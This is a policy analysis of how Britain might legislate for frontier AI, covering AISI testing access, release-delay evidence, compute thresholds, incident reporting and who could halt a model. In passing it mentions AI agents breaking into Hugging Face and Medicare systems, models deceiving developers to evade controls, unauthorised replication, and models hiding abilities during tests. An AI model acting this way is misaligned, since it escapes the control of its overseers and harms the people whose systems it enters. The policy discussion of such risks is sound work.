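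AISI tested the pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November. OpenAI launched the model within about a week, and the public learned of the result on 1 December. A single run with GPT-6 Astra typically took nearly two days, so a four-day window leaves little time to correct a setup error and repeat the run.

### Reynolds's argument against a testing duty

Five days after AISI published its results, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC's *Sunday with Laura Kuenssberg* that Britain should not make such testing compulsory. Blaise Metreweli, the head of MI6, had just called for testing before release to become the norm. According to the Financial Times, Reynolds thought a legal duty to submit to independent testing would be counter-productive. *UK business secretary rejects AI law over access to frontier models* (Constantin, 2026) draws on the BBC interview and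 on reports in the Financial Times and the Guardian.

The argument has three premises. The first is that Britain depends on models built abroad, mostly in the United States and China. The second is that a legal duty might lead companies to withhold those models. Reynolds said the difficulty would come if Britain took a legal step and "lost access to the frontier models" as a result. The third is that no country can regulate the technology alone. Reynolds described much of the race as great-power competition, and said that rules with no one to regulate were as bad as all the players with no rules. If all three hold, a British duty would deprive the country of useful technology and do little to reduce the danger.

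Britain depends on foreign companies for frontier AI. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, points out that the country has no developer of its own making general-purpose models. Smith cites a flaw in PHP, a programming language that experts estimate runs on 70% of websites, which OpenAI's tools helped uncover in October. British officials also use frontier AI to find flaws in software. Narayan told Parliament that two pilot programmes had used AI to find and address 1,352 vulnerabilities in the code of 18 participating departments. A country that lost access to the best models would be slower to find flaws in its own software, while attackers elsewhere could still use those models.

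But dependence alone isn't a reason against testing. Britain imports many of its medicines and still requires approval before anyone sells them. Reynolds also needs the second premise, that companies would stay away, to argue that dependence is a reason to leave them alone.

The third premise covers two different proposals. One is a law to slow AI development. *UK Business Secretary Opposes Calls for New AI Law* (International Business Times UK, 2026) treats Reynolds's remarks mainly as an answer to that idea, and *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away* (Corbett, 2026) also reports the claim that Britain cannot slow advanced AI with domestic legislation. This seems right, since Parliament cannot stop a training run in California. The other proposal is independent testing, and *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (Business Quarter, 2026) describes this as what Reynolds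 rejected. Testing could be useful even if nobody else required it, because British hospitals and banks would learn about a model's dangers before relying on it, and the NCSC would have time to prepare.

### Delays to releases in the UK and EU

The second premise is the easiest to test with evidence. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, published in June 2026 by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, covers 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. The researchers checked whether each one reached the UK and the EU later than the US, or not at all, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason.

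They found that companies had delayed or withheld 7% of releases in the UK and 11% in the EU, or roughly 26 and 41 releases. Of the 68 cases in the data, they tentatively attributed 56 mainly to regulation. Nine others had another main cause, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or an unfinished product.

This gives Reynolds some support, since companies have held products back dozens of times because of European and British law. But that law was mostly data protection, especially the rules on training with personal data. Products that handled images, audio or live video seemed to face greater barriers than text products. A company facing those rules may not know whether its whole training method is lawful, and cannot easily change the method for one country. A duty to hand over a finished model for testing is a much smaller and more predictable demand, provided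 the law states clearly what the test involves and when it ends.

The UK and the EU have broadly similar data protection laws, but the EU had more delays. The researchers think this is because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to clarify how it applied to language models. Delays also became rarer over time, perhaps partly because the rules became clearer and partly because the companies had become commercial businesses with proper compliance teams. The difference between the UK and the EU suggests that a regulator's conduct can matter about as much as the law it enforces.

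A simple count also gives minor products the same weight as flagship ones. The UK never had to wait for the model that ranked highest at the time on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of overall ability. The EU waited once, for 71 days, for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, though European developers could build on the model from the same day as Americans. Meta held back the largest share of its releases, about 15% in the UK and 26% in the EU.

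Smith cites the 7% as evidence that regulatory friction is already delaying British access, and uses it to argue against giving ministers new powers over AI companies. The figure is evidence of friction, but from a different kind of rule. The study cannot show how companies would respond to compulsory safety testing, because Britain has never had it. The researchers found no strong evidence that the nearest comparison, the EU's AI Act, had delayed anything. But the Act's rules for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months of the study period, and enforcement was not due to begin until August 2026, after the data ended. Figueiredo (2026) reported the finding under the headline *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*, which is accurate for the past but is little guide to what will happen once fines are possible.

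In the first five months of 2026, companies did not delay or withhold any publicly released model in the UK or the EU. But over the same period they began to offer some of their most sensitive models only to selected organisations, and US export controls led Anthropic to pull its widely available Fable model and the restricted version of Mythos. The researchers suggest that American national security concerns may now be a greater barrier to European access than regulation. Britain could therefore lose access to a model even if it does not regulate AI.

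### Whether a duty would cost AISI its early access

Officials have a narrower worry than Reynolds. According to the Guardian report that Constantin cites, they fear that AISI could lose its early access to American tools if the UK creates a new regulator. The study of release delays cannot show whether they are right, because it covers what companies sold or published, not what they showed government testers beforehand.

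The fear is plausible because a company's engineers can speak freely to testers who cannot punish it, and they get expert help in return. If the same findings could lead to a fine, the company's lawyers would probably want to approve every document and hand over only the legal minimum. *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, a paper from the Tony Blair Institute think tank, argues that becoming a regulator would threaten AISI's status as a trusted technical body. But the paper also sets out how a narrow bill on frontier AI safety should work. It objects to AISI doing the enforcing, which is a weaker claim than Reynolds's.

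A legal duty to give AISI access could also delay that access. British law has the most power over a foreign developer when the developer wants to offer a model in Britain. A duty that applied then would guarantee a test before the British launch, but the company could launch in America first and give AISI the model weeks later. At present AISI can see a model before it is public anywhere. A badly designed duty could replace this early access, which companies may withdraw, with guaranteed access that comes too late to influence the worldwide release.

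It is somewhat reassuring, though, that about 93% of the releases in the study reached Britain no later than the US. Developers evidently like to launch in both places at once, and a company that wanted to keep doing so would have to submit its model before the worldwide launch. Whether it would submit the model depends largely on how long the test takes. A few days, as with GPT-6.2 Astra, might be tolerable, but an open-ended review during a commercial race would make a later British launch much more attractive.

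Voluntary access could also continue alongside a legal duty. The duty might apply only when a company refused to cooperate, so firms already working well with AISI would notice little change. Knowing that a refusal would trigger the duty would change their relationship with AISI somewhat, but probably for the better in the cases that matter most.

### Setting terms for AI sold in Britain

Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business committee, replied to Reynolds that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. In its November report, his committee accepted that most of the advanced models come from American and Chinese firms outside the UK's jurisdiction, but it still listed the lack of a statutory power to obtain models among ten gaps in British safeguards.

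This is a good reply to the claim that one country cannot regulate alone. A country can decide what its shops may sell without controlling the foreign factories that make the goods. British data protection law already works roughly this way, and ten of the 11 AI developers that the ICO supervised made or promised changes rather than leave the market.

Making pre-release testing a condition of sale would have little effect on a foreign developer that gives its models away. The committee notes that Chinese developers are producing more and more open-weight models, which anyone can download and which are hard to control after release. Parliament could regulate a British company that built a product on such a model, but AISI could test the model itself before release only if the developer volunteered it.

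The threat also has to be believable. If a company refused to submit a leading model, ministers would have to be willing to keep it from British businesses, and perhaps from the officials who use it to repair government software. The company might guess that ministers would give way. Britain's position would be stronger if the duty took effect while a model was new and few people relied on it, or if other large markets required a similar test.

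Ministers have been inconsistent about the danger of losing access. In October the government proposed a clause for the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that, according to Smith, would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and require them to test their models. If any legal power over testing would drive developers away, so would the government's own clause. Reynolds could more defensibly argue that narrow powers linked to essential services are worth the risk but a general duty is not.

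### A convention through the G20

The UK holds the G20 presidency in 2027, and Byrne's committee has asked for evidence on how Britain could use it to secure a global convention on AI safety and security. Such a convention would address the third premise, because the G20 includes the United States and China. If those two countries required testing at home, companies could not escape it by avoiding Britain.

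The UK has some standing to try. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes it as less cautious than the EU but more willing than the US to address AI's risks, and as a leader in coordinating work on AI safety. At Bletchley in 2023, the UK persuaded 28 countries, including the US and China, to sign a declaration on AI safety. But the declaration imposed no duties, and two summits later, in Paris in February 2025, the US and the UK declined to sign the closing statement.

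The G20 presidency mostly gives a country control of the agenda. The G20 works by consensus, has no permanent secretariat and cannot make binding law, so countries would have to negotiate a convention separately and then each ratify it. The Council of Europe's treaty on AI, which covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, took about two years to negotiate, without China. A convention on frontier models would involve the military and commercial rivalry that Reynolds described. Countries look very unlikely to finish one within a single presidency, though they might agree to start negotiations.

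Even with a treaty, Parliament would have to pass a law to make testing compulsory, because a treaty does not change domestic law in Britain until Parliament legislates. Waiting for a treaty would also mean relying on voluntary access for several more years, while models kept improving at roughly the pace AISI recorded between April and December 2026.

A more modest agreement could be worth having sooner. Governments could accept one another's test results, so that a company had to submit a model only once, and could share warnings about dangerous abilities. The 2024 agreement between the British and American institutes already covers part of this. Common tests would lower the cost of complying with a British duty, so companies would have less reason to withhold models from Britain. They would help much less with a developer that refused to take part, because governments can share results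 only if someone has had access to the model.

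## Deciding what a frontier AI law would require

With a legal right to test models, AISI would have findings but no agreed way to act on them. Someone would still have to decide what level of danger is unacceptable and what a developer must do when a model reaches it. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's November report identified ten gaps that a British framework would have to close, and made recommendations on each.

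### The committee's ten gaps

| Stage | Gap | What a law would need to close it |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | No definition of acceptable harms and risk thresholds | Limits that ministers set and Parliament approves |
| Before release | No statutory power to obtain models | A right for official testers to get a model, with a penalty for refusal |
| Before release | No independent verification of safety claims | Checks by someone the developer does not control |
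| Before release | No safety evidence required | A written case that the developer submits before launch |
| Before release | Too few safeguards for irreversible release | A stricter check before a developer publishes a model's weights |
| Internal use | Weak controls on internal deployment, training and containment | Duties that start before launch, including enforceable containment |
| After an incident | No mandatory incident reporting | A definition of an incident and a deadline |
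| After an incident | No power to restrict or halt deployment | A named authority that can order a stop |
| Remedies | Inadequate liability and redress | A realistic claim against the company best placed to prevent the harm |
| Remedies | Weak protection for whistleblowers | Protection from retaliation, and an official body to tell |

The missing thresholds affect most of the other gaps, because a tester can't say a model has failed until someone sets a limit. At present each developer sets its own limits. OpenAI wrote the scale on which GPT-6.2 Astra reached "Critical", and also decided it could launch the model anyway. The committee thinks the government should decide which risks society accepts, and answer to Parliament for that.

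Britain sets numerical limits on risk for other hazards. The Health and Safety Executive generally treats a risk of death above one in 10,000 a year as intolerable for members of the public near an industrial site. Nobody can calculate a figure like that for a frontier model. *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026), reports that experts still disagree about what the risks are, how likely they are and how best to reduce them. A workable limit would probably be based on what a model can do instead, such as give a novice substantial help in making a dangerous virus.

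The Hugging Face and Medicare break-ins both fall into the gap on internal use.

The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) criticises how freely large developers can pass liability on to the businesses that use their systems. Those businesses often have fewer resources and are worse placed to spot a fault. Existing law gives victims some options. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, has examined when businesses may be liable for harm from AI under private law, according to Pinsent Masons. But someone who sues for negligence normally has to prove that the company was careless and that its carelessness caused the harm, which is difficult when the evidence is inside a model that only the developer can inspect. It is also unclear whether software counts as a "product" under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which lets people claim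 for defective products without proving carelessness.

Many victims never make a claim. In a Lords debate on 4 June, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), one peer described young job applicants who do not know that AI has rejected them. A right to compensation would do little for these applicants unless they also had a right to be told when AI rejects them.

Whistleblowers are important because companies hold so much of the evidence. Former OpenAI and Anthropic employees told the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee in October that they had left over safety concerns (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026). British law already protects workers who reveal a crime, a breach of a legal obligation or a danger to health and safety. But breaking a voluntary safety pledge does not in itself breach a legal obligation, so an employee who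 reports a broken pledge has to argue that it endangered someone. Turning the pledges into legal duties would therefore strengthen whistleblowers' position even if Parliament left employment law unchanged.

### Five approaches that depend on each other

The committee doubts that any single approach can deal with all the risks, and suggests that five may be necessary. Targeted rules would tell companies what they have to do, but only about dangers that Parliament has foreseen. A general duty on developers to prevent harm would also cover dangers that nobody foresaw. British employers have had a comparable duty since the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, which requires them to protect their workers "so far as is reasonably practicable". But nobody quite knows what is reasonably practicable with a new technology until a regulator or a court decides.

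A framework of digital rights would give people protections and remedies they could use themselves, though usually only after something had gone wrong. New criminal offences would punish people who misuse models to cause harm, but would not help with an agent that breaks into a system nobody asked it to attack. International cooperation could reach developers that British law cannot, but it depends on other governments.

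Only targeted rules or a duty to prevent harm would give British authorities a reason to step in before someone misused the American model that can guide a novice through making a virus. Those two approaches are therefore the core of a frontier AI law, while the others matter more for AI in ordinary use. The committee wants the government to publish a strategy explaining how existing, proposed and new laws would fit together. This would at least show which gaps ministers intend to leave open.

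### What the EU and three US states require

Britain would not be starting from nothing, because the largest developers already face frontier AI laws elsewhere.

| | EU AI Act | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Presumed above 10^25 training operations; the European Commission can add others | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations |
| Companies with the fullest duties | Any company that puts such a model on the EU market | Those with revenue above $500m | Those with revenue above $500m |
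| Main safety duties | Test the model, including with simulated attacks; assess and reduce serious risks; keep it secure | Publish and follow a safety framework; publish a report with each new model | Publish and follow a safety framework |
| Incident reports | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Official access to the model | The Commission can demand it | None | None |
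| Power to halt | The Commission can tell a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None | None |
| Maximum fine | €15m or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1m per violation | $1m, then $3m for later violations |

Illinois's SB 315 resembles the New York law but goes further on verification. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

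The American laws mainly require disclosure. A developer has to say how it manages catastrophic risk and then do what it said, but it largely chooses its own standard. California also makes large developers send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally, and protects employees who report serious dangers. The EU's law is closer to ordinary product regulation, because officials can examine a model and act on what they find. But the code of practice that most large developers follow to comply with it lets them define which risks are acceptable. Copying all of these laws would still not close the first gap the committee identified.

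### Which developers the law would cover

A law that covered every AI company would burden thousands of firms whose products pose no unusual danger. It would also contradict the government's position, which Narayan (2026) set out in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer from April, that rules for most AI should apply where people put it to use. So a frontier law needs a test that separates a few models from the rest.

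The most common test is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer used to train the model. Anyone who knows the size of a conventional language model and the amount of text used to train it can estimate the figure:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words and pieces of words it learns from. The 6 is there because each parameter is used in about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction, and about four more when training works out how to correct the model.

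Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Training it therefore took about 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or 3.8 × 10^25, operations. That is nearly four times the EU's threshold but well below the American one. To reach 10^26, Meta would have had to train the same model on about 41 trillion tokens.

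More efficient designs can stay below both thresholds. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model released in December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion of them for any one token, and only those count in the estimate. Its training on 14.8 trillion tokens took an estimated 3.3 × 10^24 operations, about a third of the EU threshold. DeepSeek used V3 as the base for R1, the reasoning model that alarmed American investors in January 2025. A law based only on compute could therefore miss the cheap, widely available models that worry the committee.

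Training compute is also a poor guide to how dangerous a specialised model is. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, set a threshold of 10^26 for most models but 10^23 for those trained mainly on biological sequences, because a much smaller model might be dangerous in that field. A developer can also make a finished model more capable by letting it reason for longer before it answers, which adds nothing to its training compute.

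Revenue is easier to check, and a revenue test spares small companies the paperwork. But revenue doesn't measure how dangerous a company's AI is. If a developer rents Nvidia H100 chips at about $2 an hour each and runs them at 40% of their top speed, 10^26 operations cost roughly $140 million. A start-up can raise that before it has sold anything. Investors valued Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, at $32 billion in April 2025, when it had no product.

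Tested capability is the most relevant measure. A law covering any model that could complete AISI's Zero Energy range unaided would have included both Astra models and left out GPT-5.6 Sol, regardless of model size or developer income. But officials need access to a model to test whether the law entitles them to that access. A capability test can also go out of date within months, and a model that performs below its real ability in the test would escape the law.

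| Test | Would cover | Would miss |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 operations | Llama 3.1 405B and anything larger | DeepSeek-V3 and other efficient open-weight models; small biology models |
| 10^26 operations | Only the largest training runs | Llama 3.1 405B as well |
| Revenue above $500m | Established companies such as Google, Meta and OpenAI | Investor-funded laboratories; small firms that publish powerful weights |
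| Tested capability | Any model that passes, whatever its size | Models that nobody has tested, or that hide what they can do |

The tests work better in combination. The law could require a developer to notify the government once a training run passed 10^25 operations, which would cost the company little and give AISI advance notice of new models. AISI's results would then determine whether the heavier duties applied, and ministers could add a smaller model if there was evidence that it was dangerous. A company's revenue could affect how much routine paperwork it had to do, but should not exempt it from testing. This is close to the government's idea from February 2024, which combined compute with capability. Ministers would set the numbers in regulations.

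### What a developer would have to prove

The lightest option is California's approach, which legally requires developers to publish a safety policy and follow it. This costs little and lets methods improve without new legislation. It also gives companies a reason to write vague policies, because the less they promise, the less likely they are to break the law.

Parliament could instead require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Britain has required safety cases from offshore oil and gas operators since the early 1990s, after the Piper Alpha platform disaster killed 167 people. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the company, which knows the system best. Oil engineers can draw on decades of data about how pipes and valves fail. But nobody has comparable data for frontier models, so a developer could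 write hundreds of pages without showing that its model was safe.

Independent audits would make false or careless claims riskier. Their usual weakness is that the company pays the auditor and decides what the auditor sees. Companies may also redact what is published. Questioning the prime minister on 30 November, Byrne said that Anthropic had redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe (transcript in Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Some redaction is reasonable, because a detailed account of a model's safeguards could help someone get round them. That justifies keeping details from the public, but not from the government. California lets developers redact what they publish but makes them explain why and keep the full version for five years. A British law could require them to send the full version to AISI.

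Official testing produces the most trustworthy results, but AISI cannot examine everything that matters in a few days. Its staff would probably be best used to check the few claims that a developer's case depends on. For example, if a company argues that its model is safe because its filters block biological questions, AISI can attack the filters. Burnham suggested that independent experts might be "embedded within the AI labs", which would give them more time and let them see how models are used internally as well as the finished products. They would need safeguards against becoming too close to the labs.

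### When a developer would have to report an incident

After the Hugging Face break-in, Chi Onwurah wrote to ministers to ask what reporting requirements applied to such incidents, whether those requirements were adequate, and whether voluntary commitments were still enough (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026).

Most of the public argument is about reporting deadlines. OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare breach 29 days after documenting it. A deadline of 72 hours, as in New York, or 15 days, as in California, would have been an improvement. But 54 days had already passed before OpenAI documented the breach, and no reporting deadline would have shortened that delay. A law would also have to require developers to monitor their agents well enough to notice breaches.

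The definition of an incident matters even more. California's law mostly counts events that kill or injure someone, or that cause harm on a catastrophic scale. Loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get round the developer's controls can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The Medicare breach injured nobody, so OpenAI could probably have argued that it had nothing to report.

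The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) suggests a broader definition. The committee asks whether firms would accept mandatory reporting of deceptive behaviour, circumvented safeguards, unauthorised replication and evidence that human control may be failing. This would cover near misses, from which aviation regulators learn about many dangers before a crash.

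Too broad a definition would flood officials with reports, since developers deliberately provoke deception and rule-breaking when they test models. An exemption for controlled tests makes sense, but it should end as soon as a model affects a computer or person outside the test. Otherwise the law might exempt incidents like the Hugging Face break-in, which began as a cyber evaluation.

A short first deadline would suit these incidents if the first report could be brief. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill takes this approach, and would require essential services to give notice of serious attacks within 24 hours and a fuller account within 72. The same deadlines for developers would let the NCSC warn other potential victims while the company was still investigating. A company is more likely to report early if the first notice cannot by itself lead to a fine.

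### Who could halt a model

A developer can stop its own model faster than anyone else can, and the law could require it to do so when the model crosses a set limit. This would have been enough in many past incidents. The requirement is least reliable when the company has the most to lose by stopping, for instance during a race with a competitor, or when its staff disagree with the government's testers about the danger.

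A minister could act on secret intelligence and would answer to Parliament for the decision. But the minister might be trying to attract investment from the company, or worrying, as Reynolds does, about losing access to its models. A regulator would be better protected from those pressures and could build expertise, but Parliament would first have to choose or create one. Requiring a court order would give developers the best protection against a mistake but would take time, which is Ofcom's complaint about its own emergency powers.

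These options can work in sequence. An official body could order a short pause on its own authority, perhaps for a few days, and would then have to persuade a court to extend it. The first order could require fairly modest evidence because it would soon lapse. A wrongful pause might still cost a company a great deal, so the law would need a rule on who pays for the loss.

A halt can be partial. The Ada Lovelace Institute called in July for a dedicated regulator that could compel access to models, set conditions for release and intervene when it identified harm, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). One condition might limit a model to approved users until its developer had fixed a weakness. That would be easier to justify than a ban, and a foreign company would be more likely to comply with it.

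For open-weight models, the order has to come before release because published weights cannot be recalled. The committee reflects this by treating irreversible release as a separate gap. The developer of an ordinary commercial model can withdraw it if a problem emerges, so the law can tolerate some uncertainty at launch. Publishing weights would need a stronger case, which should take account of how easily someone could remove the safeguards. The debate over the cyber bill already includes shutdown powers, but a power that applied only after a model had harmed an essential service would come too late for an open-weight model.

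### Industry's objections and the government's answer

Technology companies object to different things. Anthropic supported California's SB 53 in 2025. OpenAI asked the state to treat companies as compliant if they had already signed the EU's code or an equivalent federal agreement, so that they would not have to prove the same things several times. Britain could meet much of this objection by accepting documents that developers had written for other governments and adding only the requirements those governments' laws lack, mainly pre-release access for AISI and a power to halt.

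Meta has been more hostile. In 2024 it argued that SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill with stronger duties, would discourage developers from releasing open models because they could be held responsible for what other people did with them. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill, partly because focusing on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones. In 2025 Meta refused to sign the EU's code, saying it created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Meta's point about open models is serious, because researchers and small companies benefit from them and independent experts can study them without asking permission. It supports reserving the strictest checks for models with a demonstrated dangerous ability, but it is a much weaker argument for exempting those models too.

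Some object more generally that it is too early to legislate and that rules would stifle innovation. The peer who spoke in June attacked this as a policy of "wait and see" that had led only to partial, piecemeal and voluntary action. The committee responds that businesses and the public will not adopt AI widely unless they trust it, and cites estimates that AI could add up to £38 billion a year to British output over the next decade. Those estimates concern AI adoption in general, so they don't show that a frontier law would produce any of the gain. A more direct reply is that the duties would fall on a handful of companies, most of which already do some of what the law would require.

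Governments normally take up to two months to respond to a select committee, so ministers have until mid-January 2027. In a letter to Byrne on 23 September, before the report, Narayan (2026) said only that the "full range of potential interventions" remained under consideration. The closest to an answer since then is the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), published on 30 November. It proposes four international guardrails: humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in; developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts should be able to check their work; and AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of bad actors.

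Byrne told Burnham that these echoed many of the committee's principles, and they overlap with the gaps it identified in control, incident reporting and independent verification. They do not cover liability, whistleblowers or who would set the limits. They are also proposals for an agreement between countries. At home, Burnham asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with evaluation, and the announcement did not include a frontier AI bill. He did say that people in the labs had told the government that "intervention is needed". If those people meant it, ministers may face less resistance to a narrow law than they expect.

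## Choosing the body that would enforce the law

Parliament would have to decide who holds the power to halt a model. It could choose AISI, a new regulator that relies on AISI for testing, an existing regulator such as Ofcom, a minister, or private auditors that the state licenses and supervises. ARIA is not a candidate, because it exists to fund research.

The enforcer would need to be able to refuse both a minister who wants investment and a company that wants to launch a model. It would need staff who understand the models, and sometimes secret intelligence about who might misuse them. It would also have to start work reasonably soon, at a reasonable cost, and answer to Parliament.

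| Design | Independence | Technical skill | Secret information | Set-up | Extra public cost | Accountability to Parliament |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI as regulator | Low while it is part of the Cabinet Office | Highest in government | Good access | Fairly quick | Low | Through a minister, unless it becomes a separate body |
| New regulator using AISI's tests | Potentially high | Needs a small expert team | Needs vetted staff and a legal right to receive it | Slow | Moderate | Direct, through its own reports and hearings |
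| Ofcom with new powers | Fairly high | Strong on enforcement, weaker on frontier models | Some, from telecoms security | Medium | Moderate | Direct, through existing reports and hearings |
| A minister | None from government | Borrowed from AISI | Best access | Quickest | Lowest | Direct, in the Commons or Lords |
| Licensed auditors | Low if developers choose and pay them | Can match industry pay | Poor access | Slow | Low, since developers pay | Only through the body that licenses them |

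The wording of the Act could change several of these ratings. For example, ministers appoint the chairs of most British regulators, so a new regulator would be less independent than it looked if the minister who appointed its chair could also cut its budget after an unwelcome decision.

### Giving AISI the powers

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants tighter limits on advanced AI, proposes turning AISI into an independent regulator that could enforce safety standards for frontier models. Its plan put the regulator under DSIT, so it would now need a different sponsor department.

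The case for having AISI enforce the law rests mainly on the skill of its staff. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before launch, and with drawing technical talent into government despite paying less than industry. In 2025 it advertised research posts at up to about £145,000 a year, which is high for the civil service but well below what a frontier laboratory in London pays. Such people are hard to keep. Geoffrey Irving, formerly AISI's chief scientist, is listed as co-founder of another organisation, Resolution, among the witnesses for a 13 October hearing in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's inquiry *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026). A second body recruiting from the same small pool could leave both short of staff.

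AISI would be less convincing as an independent decision-maker because it is part of the Cabinet Office, so ministers can direct its work. At the October hearing its head, Henry de Zoete, gave evidence alongside Cat Little, the department's most senior civil servant. An Act could make AISI a separate body, but that might weaken its useful closeness to the prime minister. On 29 November AISI wrote to Andy Burnham that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them, though it was highly uncertain about this. According to Byrne's transcript, Burnham read part of the letter to MPs the next day and said it had contributed to the government's new position on AI.

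AISI also depends on the companies it would be regulating. In *Large language models and generative AI* (2024), a House of Lords committee warned about regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, and wanted better governance and transparency at both AISI and DSIT. The risk is greater in a field where people move easily between government and industry. Anthropic's witness at the October hearing, Lord Booth-Smith, was Rishi Sunak's chief of staff when Sunak's government founded AISI.

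### Keeping the tester and the enforcer apart

The main objection to giving AISI enforcement powers is that companies speak more freely to a body that cannot fine them. The most useful information is often something outsiders would not think to ask about, such as which filter the engineers distrust or what a model did in an internal test last week. A legal right to demand documents is a poor substitute for voluntary disclosure, because AISI would have to know which documents exist.

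But developers can ignore a tester if no regulator can enforce its requests. According to Computer Weekly, MPs were already worried in 2024 by reports that developers had not given AISI some of the access they had promised at Bletchley. In September 2026 the White House asked the laboratories to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had finished their own reviews, and AISI lost its early access for 17 days. AISI could not fine anyone on either occasion, so having no enforcement powers did not protect its access. British enforcement powers might not have helped much in September, since an American company would probably have put the White House's request first.

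Companies can also speak frankly to a regulator that has the power to fine them. British banks tell their supervisors a great deal, partly because the rules require it and partly because they expect to deal with the same supervisors for years. That relationship depends on a bank needing permission to operate in Britain, and a frontier developer based in California would lose less if it were refused permission.

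Even if AISI and the regulator had separate offices, the Act would need a rule about what AISI could share. If AISI passed on everything it learned, companies would soon treat its testers as the regulator's investigators and be less frank with them. The rule could require AISI to report any danger above the limits Parliament had approved, together with the test results, but protect what company staff had told it in confidence. The regulator could use the report to order a pause, but it would have to gather its own evidence from the company to impose a fine.

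This arrangement would make companies somewhat more cautious with AISI than they are now, because talking to it could still delay a launch. But they would have less reason to hide a flaw they were trying to fix.

### Air accident investigators

British aviation divides the work in a similar way. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB) finds out why aircraft crash and recommends improvements to prevent more accidents, but its purpose is not to assign blame. The Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) writes and enforces many of the safety rules, and can suspend an airline's licence.

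After the 2015 Shoreham air show crash, which killed 11 people, Sussex Police asked the High Court to release legally protected evidence held by the AAIB. In 2016 the court released film from cockpit cameras but refused to release the pilot's statements to the AAIB, partly because doing so would make people less willing to talk to investigators in future. Parliament could protect an engineer's conversations with AISI in much the same way, while leaving test results available to the regulator.

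The AAIB is also part of the Department for Transport. Its independence comes from legal rules about how it conducts investigations, and similar rules could protect AISI without moving it out of the Cabinet Office. The AAIB cannot punish an airline for a crash, but its inspectors can take control of wreckage and flight recorders, and obstructing them is an offence. AISI's access to models therefore wouldn't have to stay voluntary if a separate body enforced the law. Parliament could give AISI a right to obtain a model and let the other body penalise a refusal.

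The AAIB cannot force anyone to follow its recommendations, but an organisation that receives one normally has 90 days to say what it will do, or why it will do nothing. AISI's findings could carry the same duty to reply, though the deadline before a launch would have to be measured in hours.

Aviation is a weaker precedent for separating assessment from enforcement before a product goes on sale. The AAIB mostly investigates after something has gone wrong. The CAA approves aircraft designs for British use and is also the enforcer. The MHRA likewise assesses new medicines and acts against companies that break the rules. So British practice supports keeping accident investigators apart from enforcers, but it doesn't show that pre-release assessors must be kept apart too. One difference is that aircraft and drug manufacturers run most of the tests themselves and submit the results. AISI tests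 models by attacking them directly, so it benefits more from the developer's help.

### A new regulator

Several groups want a new regulator. In the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee's chair, Alex Sobel, calls for a single AI regulator that would set policy, monitor performance and have the "teeth" to enforce the rules. The committee wants a new body because many regulators deal with some harms from AI but none coordinates the whole system. The Ada Lovelace Institute also wants a dedicated regulator, with powers over access and release.

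The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants the government to protect and strengthen the voluntary cooperation AISI relies on and its access to talent. A separate enforcer would fit that aim better than having AISI's researchers collect evidence for fines.

The human rights committee's regulator would have a much wider job than a frontier law requires. It would deal with deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners, facial recognition and unfair decisions about workers, as well as the companies that build the models. There are good reasons to coordinate all this, but these problems involve far more organisations and complaints than frontier safety does. An official with thousands of cases may have little time for a model that hasn't yet harmed anyone, so frontier work would need its own staff and budget within such a body.

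Policy Connect's *An Ethical AI Future* proposes an independent central body, set up by statute, to lead the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum and fill gaps between existing regulators. Sector regulators would keep the work they already do well, and the central body could take on frontier models because no sector regulator covers them.

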